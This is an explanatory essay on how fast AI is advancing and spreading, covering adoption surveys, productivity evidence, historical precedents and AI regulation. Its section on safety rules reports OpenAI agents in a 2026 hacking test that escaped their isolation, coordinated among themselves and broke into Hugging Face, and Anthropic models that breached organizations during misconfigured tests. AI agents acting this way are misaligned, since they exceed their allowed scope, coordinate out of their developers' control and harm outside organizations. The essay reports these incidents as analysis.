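The clearest sign that one developer was pulling away would be a wide lead on several indexes for a year or more. Rivals would also take longer to match each advance, and open-weight models would trail the best models by years instead of months. Such a lead could come from more computing power or from AI that speeds up its developer's own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tries to measure that speedup.

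So far the evidence is mostly against it. OpenAI led Epoch AI's index for most of a year, but usually by small margins, and by November 2026 Anthropic had at least caught up on another index. Google has the most computing power but has not kept a steady lead, so computing power alone does not decide the order among the top companies. The lag of open-weight models has changed little since 2025.

There is stronger evidence that a small group of companies could pull away from everyone else, because few others can pay for so much computing power. The head of Zhipu AI has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Measurements of the lag in months do not yet clearly show this, but they could miss a growing lead because they mostly compare models that the public can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

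## How fast AI has spread since 2022

By spring 2026, three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 45% of American workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or computer code) in their jobs. It had spread at work about as fast as the internet did, or twice as fast, depending on when the count begins. But workers used it for only about 6% of all working hours, and most studies have found little effect so far on pay, total employment or productivity.

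### Workers, firms and ChatGPT accounts

Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* reports the quarterly share of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 who answer yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" in a nationally representative online survey. The share fell from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 to 31% in the fourth, then rose every quarter to reach 45% in the second quarter of 2026.

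Other surveys had somewhat different results. In a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 employees, half said they used AI at work, up from 21% in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that a third survey, by Hartley and colleagues, showed a recent decrease.

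The share of firms using AI is lower. Every two weeks the Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses with employees. Until November 2025 it asked whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025, as Esposito and Zhang report. When the Bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions" instead, the share immediately rose to 17%. It reached 24.6% in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the Census figures.

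The wording changed again that month because of a presidential order. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the questionnaire now uses the term "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

Under the old question, adoption appeared to stall in late 2025. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* pointed to a sharp fall among the largest firms and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Under the broader question, adoption continued to grow. The share of firms with at least 250 employees using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October, while the share among firms with fewer than ten employees stayed between 21% and 23%.

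The share of firms that use AI understates the share of workers employed at such firms, because most firms are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, found that 18% of firms used AI but that these firms employed 32% of workers. The survey may also miss employees who use a free chatbot without telling the manager who fills it in.

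Surveys that define use more loosely, or cover an unusual group of firms, produce much higher numbers:

- FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data come from customers of Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards, who may differ from other businesses.
- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries whether they used any AI technology. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese news report on the study, 78% of the American firms did, along with 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia.
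- The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,473 small-business owners, all of them alumni of a Goldman Sachs training programme.

The Census figure is the best guide to AI use across American firms because its sample represents the whole country and its question covers a specific period.

The most quoted worldwide figure is OpenAI's count of weekly ChatGPT users. The company announced 100 million in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. The last figure equals about one in seven of the world's internet users, though OpenAI counts accounts, and some people have more than one.

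### How far intensity of use trails adoption

The same American survey measures how much people use AI. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives most of the figures in this table, all for the second quarter of 2026:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for any purpose | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39% |
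| Work hours in which it assisted | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved | 2.2% |

The last two rows cover everyone with a job, including people who never use AI. If users and non-users work similar hours, people who used AI in the past week used it for about 16% of their working time, or six to seven hours of a 40-hour week, and saved a little over two hours. In the second half of 2024, users used it for about 14.5% of their working time, so most of the growth since then in hours worked with AI came from new users.

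The savings are rough estimates. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* relies on users' reports of how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI, and people can be badly wrong about this. In a 2025 trial by the research organization METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

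Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of research by Bick and his co-authors, also calls adoption "widespread but shallow". The researchers showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones they did with AI. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by more than half of the people doing them.

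A job's tasks only partly predict how many of its workers use AI. A common measure of how well AI suits each job predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use it, but only 17% did, probably because they handle private records. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% used AI, about twice the predicted share. Workers with at least six months' experience of AI used it for more of their tasks than newcomers did, so workers who already use AI may come to use it for more tasks even if few new people adopt it.

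Firms' use of AI is also shallow. The Census Bureau asked about 15 business functions, such as marketing and finance, and 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer. Executives in the four-country survey used it for about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28% never used it. Business use of the internet was similarly shallow in 2000, when most larger American workplaces had email but few took orders online.

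### How the starting date changes the comparison

To compare AI with older technologies, Esposito and Zhang count the years from each one's "first usable product". They choose 1977 for the personal computer, when the Apple II and two competitors went on sale, and 1995 for the internet, when it opened to commerce. For AI they choose February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2.

Seven years after GPT-2 was released, 45% of American workers used generative AI. Internet use at work reached 42% about six years after 1995, and computer use took sixteen years from 1977 to reach 46%. Measured from these starting dates, generative AI has spread roughly as fast as the internet and much faster than the personal computer.

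Other starting dates are just as easy to defend. AI reached 42% of workers around the beginning of 2026, and the internet had reached that level by 2001. This table shows how the comparison at 42% depends on where each count begins:

| AI counted from | Internet from ARPANET, 1969 (32 years) | Internet from TCP/IP, 1983 (19 years) | Internet from commercial opening, 1995 (6 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
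| AlexNet, 2012 (13 years) | AI over twice as fast | AI 1.4 times as fast | Internet twice as fast |
| GPT-2, 2019 (7 years) | AI over 4 times as fast | AI 2.7 times as fast | About equal |
| ChatGPT, 2022 (3 years) | AI 10 times as fast | AI 6 times as fast | AI twice as fast |

The same survey figures can make AI's spread look ten times as fast as the internet's or half as fast, depending on when each count starts. Both extremes start one count at a research project and the other at a product launch. If both counts start with an early research success (AlexNet and ARPANET), AI spread more than twice as fast. If both start when the public could easily get the technology (2022 for AI and 1995 for the internet), AI spread about twice as fast. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison and says that AI took two years to reach adoption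 levels the internet reached in about five.

Esposito and Zhang find that AI and the internet took equally long to spread because they treat GPT-2 as a product and count from its release. That is hard to accept, since OpenAI at first released only a small version of it, and people needed some programming skill to run it. Hardly anyone could have used it for office work. If the count starts before ChatGPT, a better date is June 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. AI would then have taken five and a half years, slightly less than the internet.

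The comparison with the personal computer is more reliable. Computers reached 42% of workers around 1991, about 14 years after the first popular models. AI took about 13 years to get that far, even counting from AlexNet.

The technologies can also be compared by how many percentage points each gained a year, regardless of starting date. Generative AI gained nearly 7 points a year between mid-2024 and spring 2026, the internet between 6 and 7 from 1997 to 2001, and computers about 2 from 1984 to 1993. This supports Esposito and Zhang's ranking without relying on GPT-2. However, the internet's figure rose from 26% in 2000 to 42% in 2001, which may partly reflect a change in how the surveys asked about it. If so, AI has spread faster than the internet did.

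Internet use at work was still 42% in 2003, perhaps because many jobs did not involve a computer. AI use could be limited in a similar way, since nobody in Bick's survey reported using it for tasks such as driving trucks or collecting biological specimens.

AI looks slower than the internet when the comparison is between employers. By the end of 2000, less than six years after the internet opened to commercial use, 88% of American workplaces with at least 100 employees used it. Nearly four years after ChatGPT, about 34% of firms with 100 to 249 employees and 41% of larger ones used AI. The surveys count different things, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. AI has spread faster among individual workers than among the organizations they work for.

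### Why people could adopt it so quickly

Appel and colleagues say AI spread this fast mainly because it is useful, runs on devices and networks people already have, and lets them type or speak in ordinary language. New users of electricity needed wiring, and new internet users in 1995 needed a computer, but new ChatGPT users in 2022 needed only a web browser. Phone companies, computer makers and earlier internet users had already paid for most of the complementary investment.

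OpenAI also helped ChatGPT spread by offering it free from the start, and most of its users still pay nothing. A worker could try it on one letter without asking for a budget, much as an Iowa farmer could try hybrid corn on a few acres.

These advantages mostly make it easier to start using AI. A hospital that wants AI to help schedule operations still has to connect it to patient records, check its mistakes and satisfy privacy rules. Appel and colleagues' analysis of how businesses use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, suggests that choosing the right background information for AI will matter for complex work, and that some firms may first need costly changes to their data and organization. These requirements may help explain why individual workers have adopted AI faster than firms.

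### Gaps between countries and education levels

In the European Union, 33% of people aged 16 to 74 said in 2025 that they had used generative AI in the last three months. National figures range from 18% in Romania to 47% in Estonia, and the figure for Turkey, which is outside the EU, is 17% (Watanabe, 2026, *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*).

Differences between rich and poor countries are larger. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of working-age people, so a score of 1 means average use per person. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The average working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as the average one in Nigeria. This measure depends on both how many people use Claude and how much each of them uses it, and it covers only one company's chatbot, so the gap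 for AI in general could be quite different. Poor internet access must account for some of the gap, since most people in low-income countries are still offline.

Watanabe also compared the gap in use between people with high and low education for generative AI and the internet. For each country, he compared the AI gap in 2025 with the internet gap in the year when internet use was about as common. This separates how unequally a technology spreads from how fast it spreads. In Greece, for example, 44% of people used AI in 2025 and 44% used the internet in 2010. The education gap was about 48 percentage points for AI and 60 for the internet.

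He could match 16 of 35 countries. The median gap was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 for the internet, and AI's gap was smaller in 15 of the 16. A plausible reason is that AI cost less to start using, since using the internet in 2004 usually required access to a computer.

But the true difference is probably smaller than those medians suggest. People still at school count as having little education, and young people use AI heavily. In Latvia, the low-education group used AI more than the population as a whole. When Watanabe adjusted for changes in countries' mix of education, AI's gap was only about 10 or 11 points smaller, in the seven or eight countries he could still match. The comparison also leaves out Germany, France, Sweden and other countries where the internet was already too widespread in the first surveys. In the United States, Bick and colleagues found that early AI use varied with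 education much as early personal computer use had.

### What AI has done to pay and jobs

It is hard to tell from early results whether a technology's benefits are delayed or just small, because the productivity J-curve predicts weak results at first even if large gains follow. The most useful evidence would be that firms are investing in reorganization now, or that early adopters outperform other firms after a few years.

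Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations well suited to AI, including teaching, accounting and software development, to government records of pay and hours. They found that the difference in how pay and hours changed between workers who took up chatbots and similar workers who did not was close to zero. Esposito and Zhang report that the results rule out effects larger than 2% two years after adoption. Users reported saving about 3% of their time.

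These records are better evidence than opinions about AI, and they are consistent with a small effect. But they are a poor measure of output, because employers may keep the gains and pay often adjusts slowly. They also mainly reflect the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could do much less than those of 2026.

AI may already be reducing employment among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. Revelio Labs, which tracks online work profiles, put the gap at 20% by August 2026. The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and hiring cutbacks at technology companies may explain some of it. If AI is responsible, it has had the opposite effect to AT&T's introduction of dial telephones, which hurt existing operators more than newcomers.

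Total employment shows no such loss. In official data up to early 2026, Esposito and Zhang found that industries more exposed to language models gained and lost jobs at about the same rates as others. In their model, a sudden large improvement in AI would have cut paid hours by 4.6%, while the same improvement spread over seven years would cut them by about 0.2% at the lowest point. The steady job numbers are therefore evidence against a sudden shock, but as Esposito and Zhang admit, they are consistent with both slow diffusion and no effect at all.

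### What AI has done to output

In the four-country survey, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity in the previous three years. The average estimated gain was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year. Executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years, though 60% expected no gain. These forecasts are weak evidence that larger gains are coming, because people who have just bought a technology have reason to be optimistic about it.

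The time American workers say they save gives a higher estimate. If they spent all of it on equally valuable work, output per hour would now be about 2.2% higher. That is roughly 0.6 percentage points a year since ChatGPT came out, compared with at most about 0.4 points a year from steam in Britain. But someone who finishes a report an hour early may just go home, so the real gain from AI is probably well below 0.6 points.

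The best evidence for a delayed payoff comes from factories. Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) used Census data on tens of thousands of American manufacturing plants in 2017 and 2021. At first, plants that adopted AI became less productive than similar plants that did not. A simple comparison shows a loss of about 1.3 percentage points. Correcting for which plants chose to adopt raises the estimated loss to about 60 points, which is too large to take literally. Older firms lost the most, partly because they abandoned management practices that had worked. Plants that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others.

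The J-curve predicts this dip and recovery, but the recovery is less certain because plants that closed are missing from the later data. The study also ends before ChatGPT and covers industrial uses of AI, such as inspecting parts and predicting machine breakdowns. Generative AI may cost less to introduce, in which case both the early losses and the later gains could be smaller.

Generative AI has spread furthest in software, so its effects should show up there early. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. They found no corresponding rise in downloads.

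The gap between code and releases is about what one would expect if writing code is only part of the job. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent on planning, testing and review. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to about 13 and the release takes 77. The team can then produce 30% more releases in the same time. Even if writing code took no time, the increase would be only about 56%.

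This bottleneck is consistent with a delayed payoff, because companies can reorganize testing and review, or use AI for them too, as factory owners eventually rearranged their machines around electric motors. The download figures are more consistent with a small payoff, since producing releases faster will not help much if many of the extra ones are minor updates or programs that few people want.

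## Whether the historical cases predict the course of AI

People who expect AI's effects to come gradually, or expect many developers to share control of it, often base that forecast on history. Their argument has three steps:

1. Certain causes slowed earlier technologies, or stopped any one developer from controlling them.
2. The same causes affect AI.
3. AI will therefore spread slowly, or stay in many hands.

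Steam engines, electric motors and telephones are good evidence that such causes slowed earlier technologies. Most of the disagreement is about whether the same causes affect AI. The prediction that AI will progress slowly is also separate from the prediction that many organizations will share control of it. About 20 American companies worked on penicillin, which reached pharmacies about four years after the first patient received it, while AT&T, a single company, took most of a century to automate its telephone exchanges.

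### The case for slow effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow effects in an essay of April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, divides the process into four stages with different obstacles:

| Stage | Example | Obstacles |
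|---|---|---|
| New methods | Language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

A breakthrough in methods does not remove the later obstacles. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suspects this is because a job is more than a bundle of tasks, rather than because anyone has found a skill at which radiologists beat AI.

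The newsletter AI as Normal Technology also distinguishes diffusion from deployment, which only makes a product available. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. When GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically, use of reasoning rose sharply. The example supports the distinction, but it also shows that a developer can sometimes remove an obstacle to diffusion with one update.

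The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a very different course. In its scenario *AI 2027*, also from April 2025, AI automates AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. The group replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest adopters set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals and courts that still make predictions with decades-old statistics. But doctors began asking ChatGPT for advice without waiting for a hospital to buy anything, and the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions.

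Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The surveys asked different questions, and neither percentage shows how often doctors followed the advice.

Bold adopters matter most where they can take customers from everyone else. A law firm that uses AI to draft contracts in half the time can do that, but a hospital that takes risks may lose its licence before it can. The effect on the whole economy also depends on how widely the technology is used. Steam added almost nothing to British growth before 1800 because so little of the economy used it.

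The AI Futures Project's stronger reply is that its scenario doesn't need hospitals to change. The adopters that matter most in that scenario are AI companies, followed by governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models. If AI speeds up their research enough, they could have vastly better systems while most offices are still learning to use the old ones.

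Narayanan and Kapoor answer that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. Deploying a much better model would still require customers, permits and experiments. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, a process in which each AI system helps build a better one. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines the term broadly enough to include cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off.

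### The case for many contributors

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which makes tools that improve one another. It keeps the best ones secret until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

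Hanson thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights. Those improvements usually come from a large community of makers and users, as they did in the Cornish mines.

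Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far a winner can pull ahead. The lead tends to be larger when a few design choices matter most and past wins make the next one easier, and smaller when information leaks, competitors share standards, or firms need one another's products. He thought information leaked more easily in the farming and industrial revolutions than in earlier transitions, which kept any one group from taking everything.

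Yudkowsky agreed with every condition on the list but added several of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this was a large part of why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Engelbart's programmers got better software but still had the same brains, whereas an AI that improves AI changes the system doing the improving. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would build on past wins any more than human teams do.

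In *How lumpy AI services?*, Hanson (2019) returns to the subject of how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large advances. He recalls that Marx and Engels expected a single monopolist to dominate each industry. Most industries still have several competing firms. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he thought AI was unlikely to be lumpy enough to arrive without much warning, and probably at least a century away.

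His view of competition has held up better than the date he predicted. Since 2023, several companies have taken turns holding small leads, and rivals have copied their advances within months. But this is not yet a fair test of Yudkowsky's argument, because people still direct most of the research.

The engineer Eric Drexler predicted that AI would advance quickly but that control would be shared. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected developers to automate research one task at a time, using many specialized AI services. One service might search for better designs while another tests them. Together, such services could improve AI very quickly without any single system improving itself or pursuing its own long-term goals.

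Critics of Drexler's view doubt that specialized services can compete with general systems. This criticism looks fairly strong, because developers have since found it profitable to train one general model and sell it for coding, translation and many other uses. But many customers run separate copies for separate tasks, so part of his view still holds. His argument also gives a reason not to assume that progress must be slow when there are many developers.

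### Whether AI can remove its own obstacles

In the earlier cases, people had to redesign factories, train staff and do the research. If AI can do this work, the speed at which people did it is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, classify generative AI as both a general-purpose technology and an "invention of a method of invention". Their example of the latter is the compound microscope, which made research more productive. They still expect the timing of AI's gains to depend on how quickly it spreads through the economy, because new technologies have historically spread slowly.

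The firm in the J-curve example had ten workers spend three years planning a new layout. If AI planned it in a week, nearly all of the dip in productivity would disappear. The firm would still have to buy equipment, stop the machines to move them, and persuade its managers that the plan would work. How much time AI saves depends on how long the planning takes compared with these other steps.

Even *AI 2027* includes limits of this kind. By March 2027 in the scenario, the leading company has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times human speed. But its progress on algorithms speeds up only fourfold, because experiments still take time and extra programmers help less and less.

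Events have so far moved more slowly than in the scenario. Shimabukuro (2026) reports that the group that wrote the scenario checked it in February 2026 and found events moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, an AI better than the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive after about 35 months, around March 2028. In April 2026, three members of the group estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, which is still very fast.

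A one-year delay would only weakly support the case for slow effects. But technical progress that stays close to the forecast is also weak evidence for the rest of the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, published a forecast in 2021 called *What 2026 looks like*. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, its predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, but its predictions about society were mostly wrong about the direction of change. They say Kokotajlo has accepted this.

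The two sides disagree about how quickly AI can learn from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has used up much of what it can learn from the internet and must now learn from real use, which safety makes slow. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that each round of AI progress would then have to wait until people had widely deployed the previous one. The AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so there is no fixed limit near the current speed, and future AI may need less data.

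A self-driving car that learned to drive in an afternoon would need as much evidence that it was safe as one that took twenty years to learn. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. Simulations can replace some of this driving only if people trust them. Software that a company can test in seconds and withdraw after a mistake does not face this limit, so AI may advance much faster in some uses than in others.

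### Evidence from AI research

The obstacles that slowed earlier technologies should be weakest in AI research, because the developers are also the users. Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 458* (May 2026) that people might soon build an AI able to develop its own successor. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he knows the work well but has a financial interest in it.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its own models do. It found that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact share is uncertain. Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling in the overall pace of its work.

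These findings are compatible. Suppose the index measures shares of working time, and the 26% of work that Claude leads now takes no time. The other 74% takes as long as before, so the company finishes its research 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude would have to eliminate half of the original working time to double the pace. Claude also helps with work that people lead, which would raise the figure, while supervision and waiting for computers to finish experiments would lower it.

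A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is still very fast. But six months of data are weak evidence of whether the share will reach 100% or level off sooner, as is true early in any S-curve. The research that AI leads so far may also be the easiest.

Cunningham and co-authors, in a September 2026 paper, concluded that AI does help to improve AI but that this feedback is not yet self-sustaining. A simple model shows what that means. Suppose one improvement in AI helps researchers make r further improvements, each of which again leads to r more. If r is less than 1, the total is:

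1 + r + r² + r³ + ... = 1 / (1 − r)

If each improvement leads to an average of r more, one improvement eventually becomes two at r = 0.5 and ten at r = 0.9. At r = 1 or more, the total has no limit, and improvements continue until something such as chips or electricity runs out. Yudkowsky compared this to Fermi's reactor in Chicago, where the chain reaction kept dying out until each fission caused, on average, slightly more than one other.

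The model leaves out time, and r may not stay constant. It could fall as the easy discoveries run out, or rise as AI takes over more kinds of research. But the model shows why feedback that is not yet self-sustaining is only somewhat reassuring. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 less than doubles the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 removes the limit on the total. Nobody has measured r precisely enough to say how close it is to 1 in AI research.

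The earlier technologies are little help in predicting the course of AI. Steam engines pumped water from the mines that supplied their coal, and computers helped engineers design better computers. Even with this feedback, people still had to come up with most of the ideas.

### Computing as a precedent

Electric motors are the usual precedent for a delayed boom, but some economists prefer to compare AI with computers. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, notes that American output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before the boom faded. He thinks the United States would be fortunate if AI matched that.

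His reason is that a spreadsheet does arithmetic correctly, whereas AI can make mistakes that look plausible. Someone with the relevant knowledge has to check its work, and Frey calls this extra work the "verification tax". Suppose a lawyer needs five hours to write a memo, and AI drafts it in a few minutes. If checking the draft takes two hours, she saves almost three. If she has to look up every case and reconstruct the reasoning, checking may take five hours, and she saves no time.

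AI's work is harder to check in some jobs than in others. In April 2026, opposing lawyers found invented citations in an emergency motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. By contrast, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by about 14% in a large study. Their tasks were standardized, which made the answers easier to check. Frey worries that firms will hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, and later have nobody with the experience to check AI's work.

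Checking AI's work takes time, but it may come to take less. Software can test code and check formal mathematical proofs line by line. Frey also relies on METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down, but those programmers used tools from early 2025. Still, a lower error rate won't help much if the remaining errors are harder to spot and a person is still responsible for them.

Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, accepts electrification as a precedent but gives equal weight to two others. One is the computer boom, which ended disappointingly early, after about ten years. The other is the period after the Second World War, when productivity grew rapidly for decades without any radical new technology. If Krugman is right about the postwar boom, a surge in productivity during the 2030s would not by itself prove that AI had caused it.

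### The reference-class problem

A reference class is the group of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. AI belongs to many such groups, and they give very different forecasts. This table adds the delay in each earlier case to 2022, the year of ChatGPT's release:

| Precedent | Delay | Same delay after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | About 80 years from Watt's patent to the peak effect on growth | About 2102 |
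| Electric motors | About 40 years from the first factory motors to the productivity surge | About 2062 |
| Personal computers | About 18 years from the first popular models to the productivity recovery | About 2040 |
| Penicillin | About 4 years from the first patient to general sale | About 2026 |

The penicillin figure measures availability and the others measure productivity, so the figures in the table are not directly comparable. Counting from AlexNet would make every date ten years earlier, but choosing a different precedent can move the date by up to 76 years.

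Looking at a longer span of history can even lead someone to predict explosive economic growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's blog post, quotes Hanson's forecast that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy will go through a transition of about a decade, after which it may double every few months or faster. It now doubles about every fifteen years.

By Hanson's rough estimates, the economy doubled every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 under farming and every 15 under industry. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming, then about 67 times faster with industry. Another speed-up in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Like the comparison with electricity, this forecast is based on history, but it relies on only two earlier jumps and very uncertain figures for the distant past.

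*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) questions whether AI belongs in the same category as electricity. It argues that earlier inventions helped people act on their ideas, while AI can do some of the thinking, so slow adoption reveals more about institutions than about AI. The essay accepts that many past predictions of sudden change were wrong, but adds that generalizing from them, if taken far enough, would rule out any change larger than those of the past.

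A large change can arrive slowly, and AI's ability to think would speed it up only if a shortage of thinking caused the delay. The COVID-19 vaccine trials had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus, and cleverer researchers could not have made that happen sooner. But AT&T needed years of engineering to make automatic switches match human operators, and AI might have shortened that work a great deal.

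Narayanan and Kapoor also see the reference-class problem, at least for risk. Their essay argues that no useful reference class exists for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, an argument they have since republished (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They can still consistently use electricity as a precedent for how AI will spread, because dozens of general technologies have spread and none has caused the kind of catastrophe they discuss. But if AI is too unusual for past cases to give a probability of disaster, critics can fairly ask how well those cases predict how fast it will spread.

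The historical cases are therefore more useful for showing what caused delays than for estimating an average time to adoption. AI is likely to face similar delays where it needs new buildings, long trials or changes in the law. Those delays are a poor guide to software that a developer can write, test and release without anyone's permission.

### When safety rules came

Governments have made rules for AI sooner than they did for steamboats or airplanes:

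| Technology | Count begins | Important safety law | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, United States | Fulton's passenger service, 1807 | 1852 | 45 |
| Airplanes, United States | First powered flight, 1903 | 1926 | 23 |
| Sulfa drugs, United States | Release of Prontosil, 1935 | 1938 | 3 |
| General-purpose AI, European Union | Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | Duties from 2025 | 3 |

China moved even faster, with rules for public generative AI services that took effect in August 2023, though these dealt largely with the content the services could produce. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report the worst incidents to the state.

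These laws came before AI's most alarming accidents, whereas Congress regulated steamboats only after many people had died. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

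The attack on Hugging Face counts against the view that harm comes from deployment rather than development, because the agents did the damage during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that connecting agents to real computers is a kind of deployment, and that better isolation would have prevented the attack. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the developer's precautions more important than their argument suggests.

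A law's date is also a poor guide to its strength. The first American steamboat law did not define a safe boiler, and explosions continued. The new AI laws have a similar weakness. They require plans and reports, but nobody yet has a safety test for models as simple as the one for boilers, which is to fill them with water under pressure.

Some of the rules are also voluntary or not yet in force. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028, according to The National Law Review. New York's law on advanced models takes effect in January 2027. In September 2026, six American technology companies signed an agreement with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Earlier that month, according to Reuters, OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules, much as aviation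 leaders did in the 1920s.

Rules may matter more for misuse than for slow-moving effects on jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker does not have to retrain an office or redesign a factory before causing harm, so the slow spread of AI among businesses offers little protection against misuse. They would rather strengthen defences throughout society than restrict who can have powerful models. To stop AI-written phishing emails, for example, they favour better email filters over limits on what a model may write. They note that controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium being hard to get, and that AI has no equally reliable bottleneck.

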